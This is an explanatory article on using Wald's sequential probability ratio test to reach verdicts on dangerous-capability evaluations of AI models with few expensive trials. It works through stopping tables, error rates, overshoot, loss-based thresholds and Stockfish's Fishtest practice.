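# Sequential statistical testing for expensive dangerous-capability evaluations

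## Dangerous-capability evaluations and the cost of each trial

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into a company's network or helping someone plan a biological attack. AI developers run these evaluations before releasing a model, and government institutes and outside specialists also run some. In *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, Carter Musheno of the Center for Strategic and International Studies distinguishes them from alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers and users intended. A capability evaluation measures what a given person, group or state could accomplish with the model, or what the model could accomplish alone.

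Many dangerous-capability results are counts of successful trials. A trial is one complete attempt at a task, by the model or by people working with it, and in the simplest case it ends in success or failure. The success rate, p, is the probability that a trial succeeds under a stated task, scoring rule and elicitation procedure. Elicitation means the prompts, tools, fine-tuning, time and computing power that evaluators use to try to bring out a model's best performance. Evaluators can't observe p directly, so they have to infer it from a handful of successes and failures.

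### Three kinds of evaluation

Successes are easiest to count in cybersecurity, because a computer can check whether an attack worked. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated corporate network called The Last Ones. A full attack on it takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to complete takeover, and AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, was the first model to complete the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The network had no active defenders, so the result is evidence about attacks on weakly protected systems but doesn't show whether the model could take over well-defended ones.

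Biology has no such automatic check because evaluators won't build a pathogen to test whether a plan works. Instead, they measure uplift, which is how much a model improves what people can do. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic gave ten biologists with doctoral-level training, but no background in weapons or defence, access to the model and up to 16 hours to write a detailed plan for a catastrophic biological agent. Several outside experts then graded each plan. Even one plan would have counted as notable capability if graders had found it credibly executable, substantially improved by the model, and clearly better than what earlier models had produced. None of the ten plans met this standard.

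Autonomy evaluations test whether a model can do long stretches of skilled work alone, especially AI research, where a capable model could speed up the development of its successors. In one of Anthropic's tasks, the model must speed up a piece of low-level code. A 200-fold speed-up counts as eight hours' worth of work, and Mythos Preview reached 399-fold. It beat the top human thresholds on every task in that suite, so the suite could no longer show a limit to the model's abilities. Anthropic still concluded that Mythos Preview was below its threshold for automated research, based on other evidence, including performance trends and reports from its own staff.

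### From a result to a decision

Developers compare such results with thresholds in their published safety frameworks. OpenAI describes two alternative conditions for "Critical", the highest cyber level in its framework. The model must be able either to find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help, or to devise and carry out new kinds of attack on hardened targets given only a high-level goal. During testing, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out capabilities at this level. It later released GPT-6 Astra as its first Critical model (OpenAI, 2026). Failing to rule out a capability is a weaker finding than demonstrating it, and a framework has to specify which of the two triggers the safeguards.

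A model crosses CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, if a well-resourced team could use the model in place of one of the few world-leading specialists it would otherwise have to recruit. In June 2026, the strongest evidence that Claude Mythos 5 might be near this threshold came from an exercise with six trials. Anthropic paired six biologists with experts in using language models and gave each pair 16 hours to design a defence against a hypothetical engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists were plant-disease specialists and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist pairs outscored all three specialist pairs.

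Anthropic read this as a sign that the model had removed the specialists' advantage. It judged that Mythos 5 did not cross CB-2, called the judgment much less clear than for earlier models, and released the general-access version with new classifiers (automatic filters) that restrict advanced biology research. The caution looks right, but six pairs are weak evidence. Generalists would have taken the top two places one time in five by luck alone, and that result would not have been very unlikely even if specialists had kept a modest advantage. Anthropic repeated the exercise in September with five teams and a somewhat stronger model, Claude Mythos 5.1. The specialists came out marginally ahead, although Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that graders could not reliably tell the two groups' work apart. The company again judged the model to be below CB-2 and kept the extra biology safeguards.

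### Why trials are few

Part of the cost of each trial is computing. Models read and write text in small units called tokens, and AISI's *Optimal stopping* reports that some frontier evaluations now need hundreds of millions of them. Each attempt at the task The Last Ones had a budget of 100 million tokens, so ten attempts by one model could use a billion. For three older models, AISI made fifteen attempts of up to 10 million tokens but only five of up to 100 million. Shorter attempts would allow more trials but would understate what the models can do, because they kept making progress up to the limit.

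Human participants cost more and are harder to find. The June exercise took up to 192 hours of participants' time before any grading began, and two of the participants were world-leading experts on the crop disease or on resistance to it. Graders need comparable knowledge, and they can disagree. Of three chemistry experts who assessed Mythos 5.1 in September, two rated it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist and the third gave it zero. In a separate test of written virology protocols for Mythos Preview, Anthropic compared four groups of only 5 to 12 submissions each. Larger studies exist, such as a laboratory trial with 153 participants that Musheno cites. It found no significant effect of AI on whether people completed a multi-stage task, but it tested models from mid-2025, and several generations have appeared since.

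Time is the other constraint. Human trials take so long that Anthropic ran those for Mythos Preview on an earlier snapshot of the model and relied on automated tests to confirm that the snapshot had comparable capabilities. Doubling the number of participants would mean either delaying the release or testing an even earlier snapshot.

### What twenty trials can establish

In November 2026 Anthropic decided that Claude Mythos 5.2 did not cross CB-2. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) agreed with the decision but asked what higher number would have triggered the threshold. A hypothesis test requires evaluators to set that number before the first trial.

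Suppose an evaluator plans 20 attempts at a network attack. She first sets two success rates. The capability counts as dangerous at p_high, say 20%, and as acceptable at p_low, say 5%. The rates between them form the indifference zone, where she would accept either verdict. She cannot derive p_high and p_low from statistics alone. An attacker with a 5% chance of success per attempt who can make 20 attempts has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once, so 5% would be a reckless p_low for some threats.

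She can now make two kinds of error. A false alarm is concluding that the capability is dangerous when the true rate is p_low or less, and its probability is alpha. A missed danger is concluding that the capability is absent when the true rate is p_high or more, and its probability is beta. The power of the test, 1 minus beta, is the probability of detecting a capability whose true rate is p_high. Her choice of cutoff sets the tradeoff between the two errors.

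| Verdict "dangerous" from | False alarm if p = 5% | Missed danger if p = 20% | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 successes in 20 | 26% | 7% | 93% |
| 3 successes in 20 | 8% | 21% | 79% |
| 4 successes in 20 | 2% | 41% | 59% |

With ten trials, the number AISI ran on The Last Ones, no cutoff brings both error rates down to 5%. A test with a fixed number of trials needs at least 50, with the model judged dangerous if six or more succeed. At the same token budget per attempt, 50 trials would use up to five billion tokens.

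Now suppose the 20 trials produce one success. The observed rate is 5%, exactly p_low. To conclude that the capability is absent, the evaluator has to reject the claim that p is 20% or more. The claim she tries to reject is called the null hypothesis. If p were exactly 20%, the chance of seeing one success or none would be 0.8^20 + 20 × 0.2 × 0.8^19, or about 6.9%. That is above the usual 5% threshold, so she cannot reject the null hypothesis. She cannot call the capability dangerous either, so the result is inconclusive.

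A confidence interval expresses this uncertainty as a range. For 1 success in 20, the exact 95% interval runs from 0.1% to 24.9%. If the true rate were 24.9%, one success or fewer would occur 2.5% of the time, as would one success or more if the true rate were 0.1%. Intervals built this way contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, and this one contains both p_low and p_high. AISI's 3 successes in 10 give an interval from 7% to 65%. The Decoder reported that a later version of Mythos Preview finished the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, which gives an interval from 26% to 88%. The newer version may well be better, but two versions with the same true success rate would differ by three or more successes about a quarter of the time in 10 attempts each.

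All of these figures describe p under the conditions of the test. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024), Peter Barnett and Lisa Thiergart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that evaluations can set a lower bound on what a model can do but never an upper bound, since better prompting or further training might succeed where the evaluators failed. They treat this as a limit that more thorough testing cannot remove. "Absent" can therefore only mean that the success rate is below p_high under the tested conditions.

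### What repeated checking does to the error rates

The percentages in the table hold only if the evaluator runs all 20 trials and checks the results once, at the end. In practice, results arrive one at a time and each trial is expensive, so she will want to stop as soon as the answer seems clear.

The 50-trial design has a 4.8% chance of missing a capability whose true rate is 20%. Suppose an evaluator also checks after 20, 30 and 40 trials, and declares the capability absent as soon as the count would justify that verdict at the 5% level in a test of that size. She would do so after no successes in 20 trials, at most two in 30, at most three in 40 or at most five in 50. Each rule alone has less than a 5% chance of missing the capability, but together they have a 7.7% chance, because a run of bad luck that later trials would have corrected can now end the evaluation.

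Repeated looks inflate the false-positive rate less when counts are small, because no whole-number cutoff gives a risk of exactly 5%, and the actual risk at each look is therefore lower. When each look carries the full 5% risk, the standard calculation for a two-sided test on normally distributed data gives a false-positive rate of about 14% for five equally spaced looks and about 19% for ten. If each look used only fresh data, the rates would be 23% and 40%. They are lower because each look includes all the earlier data, so a result that was not significant at one look is usually not significant at the next. The rate still rises with more looks, and anyone who kept testing at 5% forever would be certain to reject a true null hypothesis eventually.

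An evaluator acting in good faith might add ten trials after an ambiguous result, or rerun a suite until the confidence interval clears the threshold, because doing so feels diligent. Either practice makes it more likely that the verdict that ends the testing will occur by chance. A developer eager to release a model would end testing on a verdict that the dangerous capability is absent.

Forbidding early looks would solve the problem, but it means paying for all 50 trials even when the first ten attacks succeed. An evaluator needs a stopping rule, fixed before the first trial, that lets her end early on strong evidence and still keeps both error rates at the levels she set.

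## How the sequential probability ratio test works

The sequential probability ratio test (SPRT) is a stopping rule that meets both requirements. Before testing, the evaluator sets two boundaries based on the error rates she will accept. She then updates a running score after every trial and stops when the score crosses either boundary.

The test came out of American weapons research in the Second World War. W. Allen Wallis directed research at Columbia University's Statistical Research Group. Conversable Economist's *Lessons from World War II Statisticians* (2020) lists Milton Friedman and Abraham Wald among the group's members. Wallis and Friedman ran into the problem of testing weapons with fewer rounds than a fixed-size test needs, and Wald solved it with the SPRT. The government restricted the work at first, and Wald published it in *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (June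 1945).

### How each trial changes the evidence

Suppose the evaluator has seen s successes and f failures. If the true success rate is p_high, the probability of that exact sequence is p_high^s × (1 − p_high)^f. If the true rate is p_low, it is p_low^s × (1 − p_low)^f. Dividing one by the other gives the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better p_high explains the results than p_low does:

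likelihood ratio = (p_high / p_low)^s × ((1 − p_high) / (1 − p_low))^f

In the network-attack example, the two rates are 20% and 5%, so each success multiplies the likelihood ratio by 0.20/0.05, or 4, and each failure multiplies it by 0.80/0.95, or about 0.842. Logarithms make this easier by replacing multiplication with addition. The log-likelihood ratio (LLR) starts at zero, rises by 1.386 with each success and falls by 0.172 with each failure.

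A success is four times as likely at a 20% success rate as at 5%, so it is strong evidence for the higher rate. A failure is the usual outcome at both rates, so it is only weak evidence for the lower one. One success therefore outweighs eight failures, and a few successes can establish danger quickly, while establishing its absence takes a long run of failures.

### Where the boundaries come from

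The test sets an upper boundary, B, and a lower boundary, A, on the likelihood ratio. The evaluator concludes that the capability is dangerous if the ratio reaches B and absent if the ratio falls to A. Otherwise, she runs another trial.

To see how B limits false alarms, consider every sequence of results that would end the test with a verdict of "dangerous". At the moment each of these sequences ends, the ratio is at least B, which means that the sequence is at least B times as probable at p_high as at p_low. Now add up the probabilities of all these sequences. The total at p_high must be at least B times the total at p_low. But the total at p_high is the power of the test, and the total at p_low is the false-alarm rate, so

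1 − (missed-danger rate) ≥ B × (false-alarm rate).

The same argument for sequences that end in "absent" gives

missed-danger rate ≤ A × (1 − (false-alarm rate)).

Coad (2020), in *Topics in the Design of Experiments*, and Pérez Reverte (2024), in *Sequential hypothesis testing in online controlled experiments*, both set out this derivation in full. Wald treated the two inequalities as equalities, put in the target error rates alpha and beta, and solved for the boundaries. On the log scale they are:

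- upper boundary: ln((1 − beta) / alpha)
- lower boundary: ln(beta / (1 − alpha))

With both error rates at 5%, the boundaries are ±ln 19, or about ±2.944. The evaluator stops when the results are at least 19 times as probable under one hypothesized rate as under the other.

The sum over sequences includes those that end at any trial, whether the third or the three-hundredth, so the error rates already account for a check after every trial. The SPRT controls error across all the checks together instead of running a separate 5% test at each one.

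The derivation uses only two success rates, but the result also covers more extreme ones. A model with a true rate of 2% produces fewer successes on average than one at 5%, so it is less likely to trigger a false alarm. Likewise, a model at 40% is less likely to be missed than one at 20%. The error rates outside the indifference zone are therefore highest at p_low and p_high.

### The stopping table

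Because the LLR depends only on the number of successes and failures, the evaluator can work out every stopping point before the first trial.

| Successes so far | "Dangerous" if reached by trial | "Absent" at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 18 |
| 1 | – | 27 |
| 2 | – | 36 |
| 3 | 10 | 45 |
| 4 | 19 | 54 |
| 5 | 28 | 63 |

Eighteen straight failures bring the LLR to −3.09, just past the lower boundary. Each success along the way postpones a verdict of absence by nine trials. Two successes in the first two trials bring the LLR to only 2.77, which is below the upper boundary, so the earliest possible verdict of danger is at trial 3. If the third success comes after trial 10, the failures have lowered the LLR too far, and a verdict of danger requires at least a fourth success.

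The evaluator with one success in 20 trials had an inconclusive result. Under the SPRT, her LLR would be −1.88 and she would continue testing. If the next seven trials all failed, she would stop at trial 27 and conclude that the capability was absent. The later version of Mythos Preview succeeded in six of ten attempts at The Last Ones, so its third success must have come by the seventh attempt. An SPRT with these settings would have ended by then, saving at least three attempts, or up to 300 million tokens.

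### How many trials it takes on average

Wald estimated the average length of the test by treating the LLR as a random walk that drifts towards a boundary. The average step is 0.05 × 1.386 − 0.95 × 0.172 = −0.094 at a true rate of 5%, and +0.140 at 20%.

By Wald's equation, the average LLR when the test stops equals the average step multiplied by the average number of trials. If the LLR always stopped exactly on a boundary, and on the correct one 95% of the time, its average distance from zero in the correct direction would be 0.95 × 2.944 − 0.05 × 2.944, or 2.65. Dividing 2.65 by the size of the average step gives an average of about 28 trials when the true rate is 5% and 19 when it is 20%.

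Near a true rate of 11%, gains and losses cancel on average, so the walk has no drift and reaches a boundary only by random fluctuation. Pérez Reverte proves that in this case the average squared LLR at stopping equals the variance of one step times the average number of trials. The average number of trials is therefore 2.944² / 0.238, or about 36.

The natural comparison for the SPRT is the fixed design of 50 trials with a cutoff of six successes. Once the sixth success or the 45th failure has arrived, later trials can't change the verdict, so the evaluator can skip them without affecting either error rate. Coad calls a design that stops as soon as the count reaches its cutoff a curtailed test. The table compares the SPRT with the 50-trial design curtailed in both directions. The exact averages come from summing the probabilities of all paths through the stopping table.

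| True success rate | SPRT, Wald's approximation | SPRT, exact average | SPRT, chance of passing 50 trials | Curtailed 50-trial design, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 | 31 | 12% | 47 |
| 11% | 36 | 44 | 31% | 43 |
| 20% | 19 | 23 | 8% | 30 |

The SPRT runs an average of 19 fewer trials than a design that always runs 50 when the model's true success rate is 5%, and 27 fewer when it is 20%. Compared with the curtailed design, it runs about a third fewer trials at 5%, a quarter fewer at 20% and no fewer at 11%. The reduction is larger at the extremes, where a model that never succeeds needs 18 trials instead of 45 and one that always succeeds needs three instead of six.

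*AgentAssay* (2026) describes a similar use for AI agents, where developers want to know whether an update has cut an agent's success rate from 90% to 80%. A test with a fixed sample size needs about 109 trials. The SPRT needs an estimated average of about 52 trials if the rate is still 90% and about 34 if it has fallen to 80%.

### In what sense the test is optimal

Wald and Wolfowitz (1948), in *Optimum Character of the Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, proved that if a test's two error rates are no higher than an SPRT's, it needs at least as many trials on average as the SPRT, both when the true rate is p_low and when it is p_high. This holds for fixed and sequential tests. Coad also derives a lower limit on the average number of trials for any test with given error rates, and it has the same formula as Wald's approximation. In the example, no test with both error rates at 5% can average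 fewer than 28.2 trials at p_low or 19.0 at p_high.

This is a strong result, but it has three limits that matter for evaluators.

The theorem applies to a choice between two simple hypotheses, each of which specifies the probability of every result. Here the hypotheses are "the rate is exactly 5%" and "the rate is exactly 20%". If the true rate is 11%, the theorem doesn't guarantee that the sequential test is the shortest on average, and the curtailed design is slightly shorter. The theorem also doesn't cover problems with other unknown quantities, for which chess-engine developers use a generalized version of the test.

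The usual proof also assumes that trials are independent and have the same success rate. If ten attempts share a flaw in the prompt, ten failures are much weaker evidence than the LLR indicates, and the test will stop too soon.

The theorem is about the average number of trials, but an evaluator with a fixed budget may care more about the worst case, where the SPRT does badly.

### Overshoot

Wald's boundaries would give exactly the target error rates if the LLR always stopped on a boundary. In practice it jumps past the boundary, and the excess is called overshoot. For example, a success adds 1.386, so a single trial can raise the LLR from 2.9 to 4.3.

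Overshoot makes the evidence at stopping stronger than the boundary requires, which usually pushes the error rates below their targets. In the example, the exact false-alarm rate is 3.2% at a true success rate of 5%, and the missed-danger rate is 4.5% at a true success rate of 20%. The false-alarm rate falls further below its target because each success raises the LLR by a large jump, while each failure lowers it by a small step that barely overshoots. The 50-trial design has error rates of 3.8% and 4.8%, so the SPRT is slightly more accurate and also shorter at both success rates.

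But usually isn't always. Fischer and Ramdas (2024), in *Improving Wald's (approximate) sequential probability ratio test by avoiding overshoot*, point out that Wald's boundaries guarantee only the following:

- The false-alarm rate is at most alpha / (1 − beta).
- The missed-danger rate is at most beta / (1 − alpha).
- The two rates add up to no more than alpha + beta.

With both targets at 5%, either error rate could slightly exceed its target, reaching as high as 5.3%, but not both at once. The excess can be larger relative to the target when the other target is large. With alpha at 20% and beta at 1%, the missed-danger rate is guaranteed only to be at most 1.25%.

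An evaluator who needs a firm guarantee can use slightly wider boundaries, ln(1/alpha) and ln(beta). The likelihood ratio is an e-process, and a general inequality for such processes limits the chance that it ever reaches 1/alpha to at most alpha when p_low is true. In the example, the boundaries become plus and minus 2.996. The stopping points for absence in the table above don't change, and the deadlines for danger each move one trial earlier. AISI's result of three successes in ten attempts has an LLR of 2.956. If the third success came on the last attempt, the result would pass Wald's upper boundary but not the wider one. An evaluator should choose which pair of boundaries to use before seeing the data.

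Boundaries that are too wide waste trials. *Separating Statistical Inference from Experimental Runtime* (2026) reports results for an SPRT that distinguishes a 30% success rate from a 50% one, with both error rates set at 5%. When the true rate lies between these, the average length peaks at 56.9 trials with Wald's boundaries and at 50.8 with boundaries calibrated to give error rates of exactly 5%. Fischer and Ramdas propose another remedy, which caps the likelihood ratio at the boundary and uses the evidence this frees up to enlarge earlier steps, so the test can stop sooner while keeping its error guarantee. If each trial can only succeed or fail, however, an evaluator can quickly compute the exact error rates of any stopping table and adjust the boundaries accordingly.

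### Long runs

The SPRT has no maximum length, because the LLR can stay between the boundaries as long as about one in nine trials succeeds. Coad and Pérez Reverte both give Stein's lemma, which guarantees that the test will end eventually and that the probability of a long run falls exponentially with its length. In the example, with a true rate of 11%, about 23% of the tests still running end in every nine further trials. After 50 trials, 31% are still running, and after 100, about 7% are.

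Novikov, Novikov and Farkhshatov (2021), in *A computational approach to the Kiefer-Weiss problem*, computed how long the SPRT runs when the true rate lies between a narrower pair of rates, 5% and 15%. With both error rates at 5% and a true rate of about 8%, close to where the test runs longest, the SPRT averaged 72 trials. A fixed design needed 93, but one SPRT run in a hundred took 269 or more. With both error rates tightened to 0.1%, the SPRT averaged 388 trials at an in-between rate, more than the 322 needed by the fixed design.

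The Kiefer-Weiss problem is to find the test that minimizes the largest average number of trials across all possible success rates. For 5% against 15%, the paper's solution averages 65 trials at the in-between rate and never takes more than 182. By the Wald-Wolfowitz theorem, it must take more trials on average than the sequential probability ratio test at p_low and p_high.

Whether that is a good trade depends on how likely the true rate is to fall between the two hypothesized rates. Novikov and colleagues argue that a test's performance at these intermediate rates has limited practical importance, since the verdict there is close to a coin flip anyway, and that its behavior at the two hypothesized rates is what matters. That is reasonable for a factory that tests thousands of batches, because long and short tests average out. It is less convincing for an evaluator who tests one model, doesn't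 know its rate, and has to book participants or computing time in advance. A one-in-three chance of running past trial 50 is a serious problem for her, and she needs to decide beforehand what she will report if the budget runs out.

### Success rates after an early stop

The observed success rate is a biased estimate when the results determine when testing stops. A lucky streak at the start ends the test before later trials can bring the average back down. An unlucky streak when the true rate is high usually leads to more trials, which pull the average back up.

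In the stopping table, any test that ends at the third success has an observed rate of at least 30%, even if the true rate is 20%. Averaged over all possible runs, the observed rate is about 27% when the true rate is 20%, and about 4% when the true rate is 5%. In both cases, early stopping exaggerates the difference between the model and the boundary case.

This affects what an evaluator can publish, but it doesn't invalidate the verdict, because the error rates come from the boundaries and not from the estimate. Three successes in five attempts is not good evidence for a success rate of 60% if the evaluator would have stopped at any third success. Confidence intervals designed for a fixed number of trials have the same problem. Coad gives an approximate interval for use after an SPRT, but warns that it is very poor unless the boundaries are far apart. It is safest to report the stopping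 rule and the verdict alongside the raw counts.

### Choosing error rates from losses

So far both error rates have been 5%, a convention with no special justification here. Missing a dangerous capability may be much worse than a false alarm that delays a release or adds unnecessary safeguards. The evaluator can account for this difference when setting the boundaries.

Suppose she accepts a 1% chance of missing a dangerous capability and a 20% chance of a false alarm. The lower boundary becomes ln(0.01/0.80), or −4.38, and the upper boundary becomes ln(0.99/0.20), or 1.60.

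| Successes so far | "Dangerous" if reached by trial | "Absent" at trial |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 26 |
| 1 | – | 35 |
| 2 | 8 | 44 |
| 3 | 17 | 53 |

A finding of absence now requires 26 straight failures instead of 18, while two successes in the first eight trials are enough for a finding of danger. The average length is about 34 trials if the true success rate is 5% and about 11 if it is 20%, by Wald's approximation. The stricter standard for absence adds few trials on average because the looser standard for danger ends many runs early.

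The values of 1% and 20% still have to be chosen. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) derives an evidence threshold from the loss ratio and the prior odds. The loss ratio, L, is the loss from deploying a dangerous model divided by the loss from an unnecessary delay. The prior odds, O₀, are the odds, before any testing, that the model is dangerous.

Deploying has an expected cost equal to the probability that the model is dangerous times the cost of a missed danger. Withholding has an expected cost equal to the probability that the model is acceptable times the cost of a delay. Deployment is the better choice when its expected cost is no higher:

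P(dangerous | data) × (cost of missed danger) ≤ P(acceptable | data) × (cost of delay)

Divide both sides by P(acceptable | data) and by the cost of a missed danger. The left side becomes the odds of danger after testing, and the right side becomes 1/L. By Bayes' theorem, the odds after testing are the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio. So deployment is justified when

likelihood ratio ≤ 1 / (L × O₀).

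Kaur calls the right-hand side τ. A regulator who thinks a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a delay and starts from even odds needs a likelihood ratio of 0.01 or less. With rates of 20% and 5%, the model must fail 27 times in a row to reach that ratio. If she initially gave the model only a 10% chance of being dangerous, the prior odds would be 1 to 9, τ would be 0.09, and 15 failures in a row would be enough.

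The number of trials depends far more on the success rates than on the losses. In Kaur's example, with the same loss ratio of 100 and even odds, telling a harm rate of 1% from one of 0.5% takes 915 trials without a harmful result. If both rates are 100 times lower, it takes 92,097.

Under the rule, a choice of error rates also implies a limit on how much worse a missed danger can be than a false alarm. An SPRT ends with a verdict of absence when the likelihood ratio falls to beta / (1 − alpha), so that verdict justifies deployment only if beta / (1 − alpha) is no greater than τ. Starting from even odds, a test with two 5% error rates is strict enough only if a missed danger is at most 19 times as bad as a false alarm. A test with a 1% missed-danger rate and a 20% false-alarm rate is strict enough up to a ratio of 80. A ratio as low as 19 is hard to defend for a catastrophic capability.

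A developer and a regulator could reasonably disagree by a factor of ten about how harmful a delay would be, and by more about the prior odds for a new model. Stating L and O₀ at least lets readers see that disagreement, which they couldn't do if given only a 5% figure.

Kaur's rule leaves out the cost of further trials, so it determines whether to deploy the model once testing ends, but not when to end it. Another trial is most valuable at τ, where deploying and withholding have the same expected loss and a single result can tip the decision. If trials are cheap, the evaluator should keep testing past τ before clearing the model. When each trial has a fixed cost, the best policy is again an SPRT, with one boundary on each side of τ. The more a trial costs, the closer together the boundaries should be.

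With a loss ratio of 100 and even odds, τ is far below the starting ratio of 1. Withholding is therefore the right choice before any testing, and only a long run of failures can change that. This supports stopping early on evidence of danger. After two successes in eight trials, an evaluator using the 1% and 20% boundaries would need 36 more failures in a row to reach a verdict of absence. Those attempts would use 3.6 billion tokens at 100 million each, and the chance that all 36 fail is about 16% even if the true success rate is only 5%.

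## How chess-engine developers use the test

Stockfish is an open-source chess engine, and its developers run an SPRT on almost every change they propose to its play. Most of these changes, called patches, have too small an effect for anyone to notice by watching games, but the gains add up. In the project's own tests, version 19, released in 2026, was up to 44 rating points stronger than version 18.

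The games run on Fishtest, a network of computers that volunteers lend to the Stockfish project. A volunteer's machine downloads the patched version and the current one, plays them against each other and sends results every eight games. The server updates the LLR and ends the test when the LLR crosses a boundary. By 2023, the project could run these tests on tens of thousands of processor cores.

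A patch normally has to pass two tests. In the first, each side has 10 seconds for the whole game plus a tenth of a second per move. If the patch passes, it goes on to the second, which has six times as much thinking time and a stricter standard. Stockfish's *Creating my first test* warns developers never to stop a standard test by hand unless they find a critical bug very early on.

Maintainers still review a patch that has passed both tests, and they expect more from a complicated one. They occasionally merge a patch that failed a test. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20251101-1002* (2025) records one that passed the first test and failed the second. With the patch, the engine found forced checkmates in 3,437 of 6,554 test positions, a hundred more than without it, which is presumably why they merged it.

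### Elo and the bounds of a test

Engine developers measure strength in Elo, the usual rating scale in chess. As *Statistical Analysis of the Elo Rating System in Chess* explains, a player rated 400 points higher should be ten times as likely to win. The same formula gives an expected score, with a draw counting as half a point. For a rating lead of D:

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400))

A lead of 1 Elo raises the expected score from 50% to 50.14%.

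Each test compares two hypothetical gains, which chess programmers call its bounds. These correspond to p_low and p_high and are separate from the boundaries on the LLR, which Fishtest sets at Wald's ±2.94 for 5% error rates. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *Sequential Probability Ratio Test*, Stockfish uses bounds of 0 and 2 for the first test and 0.5 and 2.5 for the second. Developers of weaker engines, where improvements are larger and easier to find, use bounds as wide as 0 and 10.

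Stockfish's bounds are in normalized Elo, which divides the gain in score by the amount that results vary from game to game:

t = (score − 0.5) / (standard deviation per game)

normalized Elo = 347.4 × t

The constant is 800/ln 10, which makes the two scales agree for small differences when no games are drawn. When many games are drawn, results vary less, so the same edge in score is easier to detect and counts for more normalized Elo. According to Stockfish's *Statistical Methods and Algorithms in Fishtest*, developers use this scale because it makes the expected length of a test depend only on the bounds, not on the draw rate or the choice of openings.

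The developers can also work out how often a patch of a given strength will pass. If the LLR moves as a continuous random walk, a patch with a true gain of x passes a test with bounds a and b with probability

1 / (1 + 19^(−m)), where m = (2x − a − b) / (b − a).

The table applies this to Stockfish's two tests, assuming that the patch is worth the same in short and long games.

| True gain, normalized Elo | Passes first test | Passes second test | Passes both | Average games in first test |
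|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 1.2% | 0.06% | 160,000 |
| 1 | 50% | 19% | 9% | 262,000 |
| 2 | 95% | 81% | 77% | 160,000 |
| 3 | 99.7% | 99% | 99% | 88,000 |

A worthless patch passes both tests about once in 1,700 attempts. But tests this strict also reject more than 90% of patches with a real gain of 1 point. The developers accept this because every patch makes the code more complicated, and they would rather lose a small improvement than keep a useless patch.

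A fixed-size test with the same bounds and error rates would need about 327,000 games. The SPRT needs about half as many on average when the true gain is at either bound. This saving is larger than in the network-attack example because each game changes the LLR only slightly, so hardly any evidence is lost to overshoot.

When a patch removes code, the developers use non-regression bounds of −1.75 and 0.25, so the patch passes unless it appears to weaken the engine. By the formula above, a removal that makes no difference passes one such test 90% of the time, whereas an addition that makes no difference passes the usual first test only 5% of the time. The choice of bounds therefore reflects a judgment about which mistake is worse, as does the choice of p_low and p_high in a dangerous-capability evaluation.

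### Pairs of games

Two nearly identical engines draw most games that start from a balanced position, and a draw is weak evidence about which is stronger. Developers of strong engines therefore start games from openings that favor one side. To keep this fair, the two engines play each opening twice, once with each color.

The patched version can score 0, ½, 1, 1½ or 2 points in a pair of games. Fishtest treats each pair as one result with these five possible values, so its developers call the model pentanomial. A simpler model would count each game separately as a win, draw or loss.

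A parameter change tested in May 2026 shows how much depends on this choice. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260510-0949* (2026) records 20,207 wins, 38,071 draws and 19,894 losses for the patched version in 78,172 games. The table below gives the results for pairs of games, and its last two columns are for the generalized test, which is described next.

| Points from the pair | Pairs | Share | Best fit if the gain is 0 | Best fit if the gain is 2 |
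|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| ½ | 6,871 | 17.6% | 18.0% | 17.7% |
| 1 | 25,032 | 64.0% | 64.0% | 64.0% |
| 1½ | 7,174 | 18.4% | 18.0% | 18.2% |
| 2 | 7 | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

### The generalized test

Wald's test requires a single probability for the data under each hypothesis. In the network-attack example, a success rate of 20% determines the probability of every possible result. But many different sets of five probabilities are consistent with a gain of 2 normalized Elo, so developers can't apply Wald's test directly to bounds stated in those units.

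The generalized sequential probability ratio test (GSPRT) estimates the five probabilities from the data. Among all sets of probabilities with a gain of exactly 0, it finds the one that makes the observed pairs most likely. It then does the same for a gain of 2. The LLR is the logarithm of the ratio of the second likelihood to the first. In the table, the observed shares are closer to the best fit for a gain of 2, so the LLR is positive.

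This flexibility removes the test's exact guarantee. Wald's argument adds up the probabilities of whole sequences under one fixed hypothesis. If the test refits the hypothesis to each sequence, the sum no longer equals an error rate. The Stockfish documentation cites a weaker, asymptotic result that the GSPRT behaves increasingly like the SPRT as the permitted error rates approach zero and the tests get longer.

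In simulations, the approximation is very accurate at the test lengths that matter in chess. *A SPRT implementation using pentanomial frequencies and a simulation tool* reports on some 58,000 simulated tests of a patch whose true gain was exactly at the upper bound. The patch should have passed 95% of the tests, and it passed 95.0%. The tests averaged about 1,800 games, so they don't show how well the method would work with 20.

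### The LLR of the May 2026 test

For a long test between nearly equal engines, a short formula comes very close to the generalized LLR:

LLR ≈ N × (t₁ − t₀) × (t − (t₀ + t₁)/2)

Here N is the number of games, t is the observed value, and t₀ and t₁ are the bounds divided by 347.4. The formula measures how far the result lies from the midpoint between the bounds.

The patched version scored 39,242.5 points in 78,172 games, or 50.2%, a lead of about 1.4 Elo. The standard deviation is based on the average score per game within each pair, which can be 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 or 1. Across the 39,086 pairs, the variance of this average is 0.0225. An average of two independent games has half the variance of a single game, so the equivalent variance per game is 0.0450 and the standard deviation is 0.2122.

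Then t is 0.002002/0.2122, or 0.009435, which makes 3.3 normalized Elo. The bounds were 0 and 2, so t₀ is 0 and t₁ is 0.005756. The LLR is

78,172 × 0.005756 × (0.009435 − 0.002878) = 2.95,

which matches the reported value and is just past the upper boundary. A second test with bounds of 0.5 and 2.5 reached 2.95 after 44,360 games, and the patch was in.

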